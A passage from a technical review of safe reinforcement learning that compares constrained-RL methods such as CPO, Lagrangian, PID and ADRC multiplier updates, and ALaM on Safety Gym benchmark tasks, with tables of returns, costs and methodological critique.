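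The Lagrangian agents' returns fell further in the level 2 environments, which have denser obstacles, from 0.354 to 0.126 for PPO-Lagrangian and from 0.509 to 0.153 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's violation scores, 0.757 at level 1 and 0.428 at level 2, aren't directly comparable because they are relative to PPO's cost. That cost is much higher at level 2, so the same excess gives a smaller score.

### One algorithm in four code libraries

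Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 along with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. To check SafePO, they ran several algorithms in it and in two older libraries, OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and the independent RL-Safety-Algorithms, on the same ten tasks with a limit of 25. A fourth set of results comes from *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of the OmniSafe library, which covers many of the same tasks after 10 million training steps. SafePO and OmniSafe share several developers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between libraries from separate groups.

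The table gives final cost on two tasks. Ji and colleagues report cost as a multiple of the limit, so their figures for the first three libraries are converted into units of cost.

| Task and algorithm | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | SafePO | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, CPO | 49.8 | 51.3 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 23.5 | 18.0 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
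| PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 19.3 | – | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| PointButton1, CPO | 75.3 | 81.3 | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| PointButton1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 23.0 | 21.8 | 32.3 | 31.2 |
| PointButton1, PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0 | – | 33.0 | 20.8 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit in all 16 results, which cover both tasks, CarGoal1 and CarButton1 in each of the four libraries. The size of the excess depended heavily on the implementation. On PointGoal1, CPO's cost in the two older libraries was about 50, no better than the 48 of unconstrained PPO. That was about 25 over the limit, compared with about 3 over in the newer libraries.

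The PPO-Lagrangian results on PointGoal1 show the risk of judging an algorithm by one implementation. In OpenAI's library, it comfortably met the cost limit and earned 66% of PPO's return. In SafePO, its constraint cost was nearly twice as high, which broke the limit, and it earned only 47% of PPO's return. Someone who used only SafePO might conclude that PPO-Lagrangian can't meet the limit on this task.

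Reimplementing an algorithm sometimes changes its balance between return and cost. FOCOPS solves a constrained update in closed form and then fits the neural network to the solution. On CarButton1, its cost was about 150 in the original code and about 30 in SafePO, while its return fell from 53% of PPO's to 4%.

Ji and colleagues summarized each library by its ratio of average return to average cost, and SafePO had the highest. This ratio does not fit a constrained problem well, because it rises as cost falls further below the limit, which doesn't count as an improvement in such a problem. SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.64 and OpenAI's scored 0.41, although SafePO's exceeded the limit on three of the ten tasks and OpenAI's on two.

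In results from 2026, the CPO agents that Tetteh and Fleming trained on PointGoal1 met the limit but earned a reward of only 2.9, whereas OmniSafe's went slightly over it and earned 20.5.

### Where CPO recovers

SafePO's full results cover 26 single-agent tasks, 20 in navigation and 6 with a speed limit. Of the 20 navigation tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the cost limit on 12, and PPO-Lagrangian on 6. Averaged over these 20 tasks, CPO earned 67% of PPO's return at 1.32 times the cost limit, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 64% at 1.23 times the limit. The large gap between these two methods in 2019 had nearly disappeared. PPO-Lagrangian earned 36% of PPO's return at 0.84 times the limit.

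These averages depend on how well PPO did. On PointPush1, CPO earned 2.22 times PPO's return, most likely because PPO had barely learned to push the box.

CPO also did better on Doggo than it had in 2019. It met the limit on three of the four Doggo tasks, with 30% of PPO's return on Goal and 46% on Push, but it earned nothing on Button. PPO-Lagrangian again complied by doing very little, with 1%, 5% and 9% of PPO's return on Button, Goal and Push and a measured cost near zero.

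CPO met the limit on all six speed-limited tasks in both SafePO and OmniSafe, and it was the only one of the three constrained methods to do so in OmniSafe. In those tasks, the cost depends only on how fast the robot moves, whereas in navigation tasks the layout of hazards changes every episode. Ji and colleagues associate the more random tasks with larger swings in cost. CPO's predictions are probably more accurate on the speed-limited tasks because the cost estimates are less noisy.

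OpenAI's version of CPO still exceeded the speed limit on three of the six tasks, by as much as 85% on Walker2d. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues split the control of one simulated robot between several agents. Multi-agent CPO exceeded the limit on four of seven speed-limited tasks, while multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian met it on all seven. The Lagrangian agents used almost none of their allowance on six of those tasks, so they may have been more cautious than necessary.

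During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost spent more time than CPO's both far above the limit and far below it, so its final cost depends more on when training stops.

### The closest thing to a fixed penalty

OmniSafe tested P3O, which applies a constant weight only to predicted cost above the limit. It is the closest method in these tables to a fixed penalty. Each cell gives the return and then the final cost on the eight navigation tasks.

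| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 25.5, 43.3 | 27.0, 26.8 | 13.3, 21.7 | −1.1, 50.6 |
| CarButton1 | 0.8, 37.9 | −0.4, 37.5 | 0.3, 55.5 | −2.1, 43.8 |
| CarGoal2 | 3.6, 32.7 | 3.7, 40.0 | 1.6, 13.8 | −0.1, 43.9 |
| CarButton2 | 0.2, 48.6 | −1.7, 20.4 | 0.8, 47.9 | 0.1, 85.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.5, 28.8 | 18.5, 23.0 | 13.0, 25.8 | 1.6, 31.1 |
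| PointButton1 | 4.0, 40.0 | 6.9, 31.2 | 4.6, 20.8 | −0.3, 52.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 2.5, 40.8 | 4.6, 26.0 | 2.0, 41.2 | 0.3, 65.8 |
| PointButton2 | 5.1, 48.9 | 5.4, 25.1 | 0.9, 33.7 | 0.3, 28.5 |

P3O exceeded the limit on every task and earned almost no return. Its average cost over the eight tasks was 50, compared with 40 for CPO, 33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 29 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Gao and colleagues had found that P3O reduced cost too slowly on navigation tasks. The OmniSafe result is a poor test of constant penalties in general, because the page reports one default setting and no sweep of weights.

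Few agents in the table meet the limit. PPO-Lagrangian meets it on three tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian on two, though TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds it by less than 2 on three others. Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 184 on the same tasks, so even the worst of these methods removed most of the cost. Under the 2019 formula, the average costs give a normalized violation of about 0.03 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.16 for CPO. The Lagrangian scores are close to those of 2019, while CPO's is less than half its 2019 score of 0.36 on Point and Car, but the comparison is rough because the task lists differ.

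CPO's improvement came with a loss of return. It kept 90% of PPO's return on Point and Car in 2019 but 27% in the OmniSafe results, the same as TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO had more violations than TRPO-Lagrangian at that return, so it no longer offered higher return in exchange for less safety.

The PPO-based methods varied much more than the others. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarButton2 was 48 with a standard deviation of 103, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was 20 with a standard deviation of 14. A few very bad results may explain why PPO-Lagrangian did not meet the limit there.

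One simple method, which ends an episode as soon as the agent's accumulated cost reaches the limit, met the limit on all 14 tasks that OmniSafe reports. The PPO version earned a reward of 4.5 on CarButton1 and 6.6 on CarGoal2, more than any of the four methods in the table. The method meets the limit because ending the episode prevents the robot from incurring more cost. On many tasks, the final cost was exactly 25, which means that the agents reached the limit in every episode. A designer can use this method only if something can safely stop the robot in mid-task.

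### A limit of zero

The experiments described so far allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the limit to 0 in *GUARD*. They built every algorithm on TRPO, with the same networks and training procedure, so that differences in performance would come from how each one handles safety. They tested nine robots, including two robot arms and a drone, and averaged the results over two seeds.

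In the Goal task with eight hazards, the robots reached these final returns and costs:

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2, 7.5 | 25.5, 2.5 | 25.9, 3.2 |
| Walker | 56.7, 9.8 | 33.8, 3.4 | 51.9, 8.0 |
| Ant | 59.4, 8.0 | 35.0, 2.8 | 60.2, 8.1 |
| Humanoid | 11.7, 8.2 | 6.1, 7.7 | 12.0, 6.1 |
| Arm with three joints | 19.9, 23.9 | 6.1, 2.1 | 16.3, 22.1 |

No algorithm reached a cost of 0 with any of the nine robots. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on seven of them, but also a lower return. CPO was nearly as good as TRPO-Lagrangian on the simple Point robot, but on the Ant it did no better than TRPO, which ignored cost. Zhao and colleagues noted that the 2019 benchmark had produced the same pattern.

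The hazards in this task are sparser than in Safety Gym, and even unconstrained TRPO had a cost below the customary limit of 25 with every robot. The same algorithm can look safe or unsafe depending on the limit the experimenter picks.

With a cost limit of 0, reducing violations again lowered the return. In the Defense task, where a robot must keep mobile targets out of a circle, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the Walker's cost from 52 to 0.8, but its return fell from 63 to −222. CPO ended with a return of 32 and a cost of 15.

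At a limit of 0, the ordinary multiplier update can never lower the multiplier, because cost cannot go below 0. With GUARD's step size of 0.005, an average cost of 5 per episode would raise the multiplier by 0.025 at each update, bringing it to 5 after 200 updates. Each unit of cost would then cancel five units of reward, and the penalty would keep growing until the agent stopped incurring any cost. At a limit of 25, a multiplier that has grown too large falls once the average cost drops below the limit.

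GUARD also tested TRPO-IPO, which has a constant coefficient and adds the logarithm of the unused cost allowance to the objective. Zhao and colleagues ranked it last among the penalty-based methods on both return and cost. The test was unfair to it, however, because the logarithm is defined only for policies strictly under the cost limit. The limit was 0, and no policy can have a cost below 0.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, also used a cost limit of 0, on Safety Gym's Push tasks. They trained each baseline with four seeds, using its inventors' code, and ran the final policies for 50 episodes. They also added a robot called Mass. Each cell gives the share of episodes in which the robot pushed the box to its target, then the average cost.

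| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 11%, 28.0 | 1%, 1.4 | 5%, 0.0 |
| PointPush1 | 77%, 5.0 | 0%, 8.3 | 8%, 1.4 |
| CarPush1 | 83%, 14.4 | 2%, 2.3 | 11%, 3.6 |
| AntPush1 | 2%, 9.4 | 0%, 0.0 | 0%, 0.0 |
| PointPush2 | 40%, 27.4 | 3%, 4.8 | 2%, 4.7 |
| CarPush2 | 38%, 41.6 | 1%, 54.0 | 0%, 7.3 |

The Lagrangian agents almost never completed the task, and most of them still hit obstacles. Yang and colleagues attributed the low returns to unstable training. A multiplier that can only rise is another likely cause, since it would eventually outweigh any reward for pushing the box. CPO succeeded far more often, but its constraint cost was always higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's.

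Some of these costs are very noisy. In a second evaluation, Yang and colleagues let each episode continue after the box reached its target, which should either raise the cost or leave it unchanged. Yet PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarPush2 fell from 54.0 to 4.2. A few bad episodes could produce such a difference, and 50 episodes are too few to average them out.

TRPO-Lagrangian did no better on a real robot arm that pushed a box around hazards, where it completed none of ten trials and had a cost of 0. Yang and colleagues' method completed eight, also at a cost of 0. Their agent only chooses intermediate targets, and a separate planner finds a path to each one that avoids the obstacles. The planner needs to know where the obstacles are and assumes that they do not move. The baselines did not use this information in this form.

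They also tried replacing the planner with a policy trained by PPO-Lagrangian to reach nearby targets safely. The policy's cost never fell to 0 during training, even though each trip was short, and the combined system hit obstacles with all three robots they tested.

Yang and colleagues' planner has its own multipliers on the constraints that a path must satisfy. They kept these fixed during training to save computation and encourage exploration, and the agent violated the safety constraints. When they let the planner adjust the multipliers for each path at test time, violations fell to almost none. This is a rare case of fixed and adjusted multipliers in the same system, but the multipliers may explain only part of the improvement, because the agent was exploring during training and acting on its learned policy at test time.

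## Multiplier updates built to reduce overshoot

The plain Lagrangian update sets the multiplier λ by adding up past violations, so λ rises too late and then stays high for too long. Stooke and colleagues made λ also respond to the current violation and to whether it is growing. Their rule has the three terms of a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at a set value.

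### The PID rule

After batch k, the program has an estimate Ĵ_k of the average cost per episode. It computes three quantities and combines them:

$$\Delta_k = \hat J_k - d \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k) \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\; \hat J_k - \hat J_{k-1})$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr)$$

Δ is the excess cost over the limit d, I is the running sum of the excess, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous batch. The designer chooses the three coefficients. If K_P and K_D are both zero, the rule reduces to the plain Lagrangian update.

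The proportional term raises λ in the same batch in which cost exceeds the limit and removes the extra penalty as soon as cost comes down. The derivative term raises λ when cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit. It ignores falling cost, so it never weakens the penalty on an agent that is becoming safer. The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero when cost stays at the limit, and only the running sum can then keep λ at the value the agent needs.

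Suppose the limit is 25, K_P and K_D are 0.05, and K_I is 0.01. Cost rises from 35 to 45, which brings the running sum to 80. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so λ is 2.3. In the next batch, cost falls to 30 and the running sum reaches 85. The terms become 0.25, 0.85 and 0, and λ drops to 1.1. With the integral term alone, λ would have risen from 0.80 to 0.85, so the penalty would have been small when the violation was large and slightly larger when it was nearly over.

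Without the floor of zero on the running sum, ten batches at a cost of 0 would take the sum from 0 to −250, and the agent could later exceed the limit by a total of 250 before the integral term began to penalize it.

### How the proportional term adds friction

In the oscillator analysis of the plain update, the policy behaves like a weight on a spring, and the curvature of return and cost provides the friction. A proportional term makes λ change at the rate

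$$\dot\lambda = K_I\, g(x) + K_P\, \dot g(x)$$

where g is the cost minus the limit. Substituting this into the equation for the policy's parameters gives

$$\ddot x + \bigl(A + K_P\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\dot x + K_I\, g(x)\nabla g = 0$$

The added matrix is the outer product of a vector with itself, so it has no negative eigenvalues. It damps motion only along the direction in which cost changes. The equilibrium stays the same because the new term is zero when nothing is moving.

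The one-number policy from the earlier section has a return of 20x − x², a cost of 10x and a limit of 25. Its friction was 2, and its spring stiffness was 25 at an integral coefficient of 0.25. Since ∇g is 10, the proportional term adds 100 K_P to the friction, so a K_P of 0.08 raises it from 2 to 10. The oscillation disappears at that value because 10² is four times the stiffness.

| K_P | Peak cost | Total excess over the limit | Does cost swing below the limit? | Time until cost stays within 1 of the limit |
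|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 13 | Yes | 3.1 |
| 0.08 | 36 | 6 | No | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 6 | No | 2.2 |

The last column measures time from when cost first reaches the limit. At K_P = 0.08, λ peaks at 1.56, close to its optimal value of 1.5. Without the proportional term, λ peaks at 2.29.

Raising K_P cannot bring the total excess below λ*/K_I = 1.5/0.25 = 6, because only the running sum can hold λ at its final value. The proportional term removes the excess that the swings add. A very large K_P lowers the peak but keeps the agent slightly over the limit for longer, so the total is still 6. Reducing the total further requires a larger K_I or a λ that starts above zero.

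The derivative term behaves more like extra weight on the spring. With K_D = 0.01 and no proportional term, the one-number agent's cost rises half as fast as before when it approaches the limit, and the peak falls from 48 to 42. In the general equations, this term weakens the existing friction as well as the spring, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability. Its advantage is that it responds as cost approaches the limit, so it avoids Yu and colleagues' objection to penalties that switch on only after average cost has crossed the limit.

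Both new terms pass noise directly to λ. A batch of 13 episodes that includes one with an unusual cost of 250 raises the average by about 19, and with K_P = 0.08 this adds 1.5 to λ in a single update, which equals the optimal multiplier. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the inputs. Their proportional term used a running average that kept 95% of its old value at each update, and their derivative term compared costs 15 updates apart. The smoothing brings back some of the delay the new terms were meant to remove.

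### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues wanted every policy produced during training to stay within the limit, so they judged each run by a single figure of merit:

$$C_{FOM} = \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)$$

This violation measure adds up the excess cost at every update without subtracting cost below the limit, so it is stricter than the cost rate of the 2019 benchmark. Noise alone also raises the total. If a steady agent's batch averages scatter around the limit with a standard deviation of 10, each update adds about 4 on average, and a run of 40 million steps, or about 3,000 updates, accumulates about 12,000. The total is useful for comparing runs of equal length in the same environment but means little by itself.

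"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" added its controller to PPO and tested it in four Safety Gym environments, with constraint limits of 25 in PointGoal1, 50 in CarButton1, 50 in DoggoGoal2 and 50 to 200 in DoggoButton1. In each environment, it varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, set K_P to 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Ordinary PPO far exceeded every limit, so the limits did constrain the agents.

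On DoggoButton1, the plain method with K_I = 0.01 oscillated at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at all four limits and kept return high. On DoggoGoal2, either proportional coefficient reduced most of the oscillation to noise level once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and return stayed relatively high when K_I was below 0.1.

In all four environments, the proportional term lowered the figure of merit for every K_I below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term was already fast enough to dominate. The plain method could therefore match the safety of the PI version (proportional and integral terms only) with a very large K_I, but its return fell. Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against the figure of merit on DoggoGoal2, and the PI runs reached combinations of high return and low violation that no setting of the plain method reached.

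"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" attributes the plain Lagrangian method's lower return on DoggoButton1 at K_I = 0.1 to extreme swings in the multiplier, which is the weight on cost. With the same cost limit of 200, the PI version with K_I = 0.001 kept the multiplier fairly steady, so the agent could learn from reward at every update and earned a higher return.

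A derivative term removed the overshoot on DoggoButton1 that remained under both plain and PI control. It also slowed the rise in cost near the limit, which would give a person monitoring the system more time to intervene. When the limit was raised after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1, cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less with the derivative term than without it.

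The comparison with the plain method is fairer than most in this literature. The plain method's main parameter, K_I, went through the same wide sweep as the new method's, so the gain does not depend on one badly chosen baseline setting. However, Stooke and colleagues wrote both versions themselves and tuned them by hand.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" claims a new state of the art on the 2019 benchmark, but the claim is hard to confirm. The paper tested neither CPO nor an agent with a fixed penalty, relying instead on the 2019 finding that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Only PointGoal1 used the 2019 limit of 25. A Doggo agent with a limit of 200 is allowed to spend a fifth of its steps in contact with hazards, so its success does not show that PID control would let Doggo agents earn reward at a limit of 25, which the 2019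 agents failed to do.

### Removing the units of reward

A PID rule has three coefficients where the plain rule has one, and the effect of all three depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing every coefficient by ten. Stooke and colleagues saw this in their integral-only runs, where K_I = 0.1 with rewards multiplied by 10 gave the same learning curves as K_I = 0.01 with ordinary rewards and K_I = 0.001 with rewards multiplied by 0.1.

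Their remedy rescales the cost side of each policy update:

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_c, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert}$$

The factor β is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient, so at λ = 1 reward and cost have equal weight in the policy update, whatever their units.

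At the constrained optimum, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient, so β equals λ* and the multiplier settles at 1. At the limit in the one-number example, return rises by 15 and cost by 10 per unit of x, so β is 1.5. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises β to 15, but the multiplier still settles at 1.

The rescaling made the three learning curves nearly identical in the PointGoal1 test of reward scale described earlier (K_I = 0.001, K_P = 0.1), and did the same on DoggoGoal2 with the integral term alone. A second version of β, based on how far a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each move the policy, also worked but gave less uniform curves.

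The rescaling makes 1 an obvious starting value for λ, although Stooke and colleagues started it at 0. The controller's coefficients still depend on the units of cost, because they are multiplied by an excess measured in those units.

This rescaling does not work for a fixed penalty. The return and cost gradients point the same way all along a smooth return-cost frontier, so a rescaled weight of 1 balances them at every level of cost. A designer who fixed the weight at 1 could not select a particular level, and any larger weight would keep pushing cost down regardless of the limit. A learned multiplier avoids this problem because the limit enters separately, through the excess Δ.

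### Tracking a moving target with ADRC

PID control replaces one sensitive coefficient with three, and their best values may change from task to task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering, to set some of the coefficients automatically. ADRC treats everything the controller cannot predict as one unknown disturbance, estimates it from recent measurements and cancels it.

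The first of the method's two parts is a moving target r. PID control measures excess cost from the limit d, so an agent that starts far over the limit gets a sudden heavy penalty. ADRC measures it from a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to d. If cost starts level at 60, the limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the target is 51 after 10 units of time, 32 after 30 and 26 after 50. During this period, the agent may exceed the real limit by a shrinking margin. If the agent starts below the limit, so does the target, and the penalty can begin before cost reaches the limit.

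The second part is the disturbance estimate, which Zhang and colleagues call an observer. After some algebra, the whole rule becomes a PID rule on the error e, the cost minus the moving target:

$$\lambda = (a + \omega b)\,e + \omega a \int e\,dt + (b + \omega)\,\dot e - \ddot r$$

The designer chooses a and b. The observer's speed ω appears in all three PID coefficients, so a larger ω strengthens the whole response. During training, the program estimates from recent costs how sharply the disturbance can change and computes a value that ω must exceed for the method to be stable.

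Zhang and colleagues describe plain and PID Lagrangian updates as special cases of this rule, but this holds only if b can be negative, and the method requires a, b and ω to be positive. Multiplying out the coefficients shows that K_I is then always smaller than K_P × K_D. The PID baseline in their experiments used K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. Its K_I is ten times K_P × K_D, so no permitted setting of ADRC reproduces it.

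The ADRC paper proves that the rule keeps average cost within a bounded distance of the target, and that the bound is smaller for a larger ω. The proof uses a simplified model in which λ directly controls the acceleration of cost, which the paper says is not a physical model of the environment. With the default a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the model's equations predict that an error in cost would oscillate with a period of about 20 time units and take about 140 time units to halve. The theory therefore does not explain why training under ADRC should be smooth, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

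### ADRC's results during and after training

Zhang and colleagues tested each multiplier rule with PPO, TRPO and two algorithms that reuse stored experience, DDPG and TD3. They used the OmniSafe library and ran three robots (Car, Racecar and Ant) on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle). Every combination ran with five seeds, 4 million steps and a cost limit of 25.

The table gives the average cost per episode over the whole of training for the Car and Racecar robots, from the paper's appendix.

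| Task | PPO, plain | PPO, PID | PPO, ADRC | TRPO, plain | TRPO, PID | TRPO, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 84 | 69 | 34 | 45 | 37 | 30 |
| CarCircle | 34 | 31 | 19 | 26 | 24 | 16 |
| CarGoal | 40 | 34 | 22 | 31 | 26 | 20 |
| CarPush | 43 | 34 | 29 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| RacecarButton | 91 | 103 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| RacecarCircle | 50 | 41 | 36 | 34 | 23 | 17 |
| RacecarGoal | 54 | 49 | 30 | 44 | 31 | 22 |
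| RacecarPush | 36 | 50 | 29 | 31 | 24 | 18 |

ADRC had the lowest average cost in every row, with both algorithms. Its average cost was still above 25 on six of the eight tasks with PPO and on two with TRPO. The Ant tasks add little to the comparison, because every method kept average cost under the limit there.

The paper also reports the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the share was 81% with the plain multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. This measure favours agents that stay far below the limit, since an agent that meets the constraint with an average cost of exactly 25 can still exceed it in about half of its episodes. The headline claim of up to 74% fewer violations comes from the most favourable comparison.

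ADRC's advantage was smaller with DDPG and TD3. On CarButton, DDPG averaged about 83 with the plain multiplier and 84 with ADRC. On RacecarButton, ADRC had a higher average cost than the plain multiplier with both algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues compared the final policies trained with ADRC and PID on two tasks that limit speed. On Swimmer, all the agents met the limit, with average costs of 17 and 19 for ADRC and 22 and 21 for PID. On Hopper, the PPO agent with PID ended with a cost of 48, almost twice the limit, while the PPO agent with ADRC ended with a cost of 8 and earned slightly more reward. Both TRPO agents met the limit on Hopper, and the one with ADRC earned more reward.

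The comparison with RCPO, a 2018 method that learns its multiplier slowly, used three seeds on two speed-limited tasks and shows that the extra caution can have drawbacks.

| Task and method | Training episodes over the limit | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RCPO | 18% | 2,297 | 15 |
| HalfCheetah, RCPO with ADRC | 0% | 1,642 | 10 |
| Hopper, RCPO | 38% | 1,555 | 38 |
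| Hopper, RCPO with ADRC | 3% | 1,249 | 9 |

On Hopper, the final policy broke the limit without ADRC and met it with ADRC, but ADRC's return was a fifth lower. On HalfCheetah, both final policies met the limit, and ADRC had fewer violations during training but 28% less return. Another Lagrangian method, PDO, had the highest final return on HalfCheetah (2,469) and the lowest final cost (6), even though it exceeded the limit in 32% of its training episodes. Ranking methods by final policy can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by training violations.

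The same experiments included IPO, the closest of the compared methods to a fixed penalty, which applies a constant coefficient to the logarithm of the unused allowance. On HalfCheetah, it ended within the limit, at 16, and exceeded the limit in 29% of training episodes. On Hopper, it ended just over the limit, at 28, and exceeded it in 52% of training episodes.

### How far to trust the ADRC comparison

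The baselines used one set of OmniSafe default coefficients for all tasks with PPO and TRPO. Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity test shows that the choice of coefficients affects PID's results. On CarPush with PPO, average training cost was 35 with the default K_D of 0.01 and 121 with K_D = 0.001. On CarButton, it was 90 with the default and 68 with K_D = 0.1, so tuning could have produced a better baseline.

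ADRC is also sensitive to its settings. With PPO on CarPush, increasing the setting a from 0.1 to 1 raised average cost from 13 to 48, while PID averaged 35 and the plain multiplier 26. Changing the speed of the moving target from 0.1 to 0.15 gave an average cost of 30, also worse than the plain multiplier. The paper's statement that every tested value beat the baselines holds for the RacecarGoal results it accompanies, but not for CarPush.

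Results for the same method on the same task differ a great deal between experiments. PPO with ADRC had an average cost of 34 on CarButton in the main comparison but 59 in the ablation study, where the researchers removed one component at a time. In the ablation study, it did no better than a version without the moving target. With TRPO, each of the two components helped on that task.

Some of the tables also contradict each other. Several rows listed under CarPush in the main text appear under CarGoal in the appendix, with the plain and PID labels swapped for DDPG and TD3. The results for the two components of the ablation study are swapped in the same way. These look like copying errors, but they leave it unclear whether PID beat the plain multiplier in the affected rows.

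Zhang and colleagues tested robustness to noise by adding increasing noise to TRPO with ADRC on Swimmer and comparing the results with a single PID run. ADRC's return during training fell from 36 without noise to 12 at the highest noise level. The PID result is identical to the noise-free one elsewhere in the paper, so the test does not establish which rule handles noise better.

In a small case study, the final policies of three TRPO agents each drove the Car around a circle for one episode of 5,000 steps. The agent with the plain multiplier took 496 unsafe steps, compared with 320 for PID and 132 for ADRC. The limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows 125 in an episode of this length, so the ADRC agent came close to complying, while the plain agent took about four times the allowed number. One episode from one policy per method is weak evidence, but it agrees with the larger comparison.

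ADRC's experiments are more informative about PID control because PID's inventors did not run them. With TRPO, PID had a lower average cost than the plain multiplier on all eight Car and Racecar tasks, though the difference on RacecarButton was negligible. With PPO, it was lower on six and higher on two. With both DDPG and TD3, it was higher on at least four of the eight. The plain multiplier's step size was 0.035 and PID's integral coefficient was 0.01, so the two rules differed in more than the added terms. These results support part of the 2020 result, that PID helps with TRPO and usually with PPO, but not the idea that it reduces violations with any base algorithm.

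### Quadratic penalties and multiplier networks

A quadratic penalty on cost above the limit adds much the same damping as the proportional term. With a learned multiplier λ and a penalty weight ρ, the total weight on cost is λ plus ρ times the excess. The second term changes immediately with the excess, as K_PΔ does, while λ changes slowly. Stooke and colleagues noted this similarity, but also that the quadratic penalty adds another damping term, which depends on the curvature of the cost and can be negative. CSPO, the method of Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon described earlier, combines a learned multiplier with a quadratic penalty.

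ALaM, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, applies the same pairing to limits on every state. It was developed by the Zhang and colleagues who analyzed why multiplier networks oscillate, not the team behind ADRC. A network outputs λ for each state x, and F(x) is the expected discounted cost from that state onward. The quadratic penalty responds immediately to violations. The program raises ρ by 1% whenever violations exceed 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

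ALaM also changes how the network learns by computing a target value for λ in each state, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), and training the network to match these targets. It does this five times after every 200 policy updates. The usual method instead adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises λ in states with too much cost. Because the network's outputs depend on its parameters in a complicated way, a step of the right size for the parameters can change λ by the wrong amount.

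The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, and that return is concave and the cost from every state is convex, both as functions of the policy. Return is not generally concave in the policy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the time-share argument from the zero-gap proof is hard to extend to problems with a separate constraint for every state.

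ALaM was the new method in the comparison described earlier, which covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. The robots ranged from Point to Ant, the tasks included Goal, Button, Circle and speed limits, and each run lasted 4 million steps. The tolerance was a discounted future cost of 0.1 from each state, instead of the customary 25 per episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, one unsafe step in every thousand, evenly spread, gives a discounted cost of 0.1, so this limit is roughly 25 times as strict.

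The experiments compared ALaM with seven baselines. Five used SAC, as ALaM does, and each handled the constraint differently, with a single plain multiplier, a PID multiplier, a plain multiplier network, an earlier augmented Lagrangian method, or separate treatment of safe and unsafe regions. The other two, P3O and CRPO, have no multiplier. P3O instead applies a constant penalty to the excess over the constraint limit.

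Over the last tenth of training, ALaM had the best combination of normalized return and cost, averaged over the tasks. PID and the earlier augmented method partly reduced the oscillations of the plain multiplier, but often lowered return. On the harder Button tasks, the plain multiplier, P3O and CRPO severely violated the constraint, while PID became too cautious and earned little return.

During training, ALaM had fewer violations than the plain multiplier network on PointCircle2 and SwimmerVelocity, the two tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely. They presented these results as learning curves, without a total such as the 2020 figure of merit, so the size of the reduction is hard to state. When they replaced the matching step with the usual incremental parameter updates, oscillations increased and performance fell, which supports including the matching step in the design.

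The poor results for P3O and CRPO deserve less weight than the others. Both discard their experience after each update, so they learn less per step than SAC. The 4 million training steps are also less than half the number used for P3O in OmniSafe. The five SAC baselines are a better test, although the team that designed ALaM also chose the baselines' settings.

The ALaM results are a second outside test of PID control, and they are less favourable to it than the ADRC results with TRPO. A PID multiplier stabilised training but made the agents cautious. Zhang and colleagues add that PID often fails to beat the plain update in practice, citing an independent test in which Spoor and colleagues compared both methods of learning the multiplier with a range of fixed multipliers.

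## A sweep of fixed multipliers against learned ones

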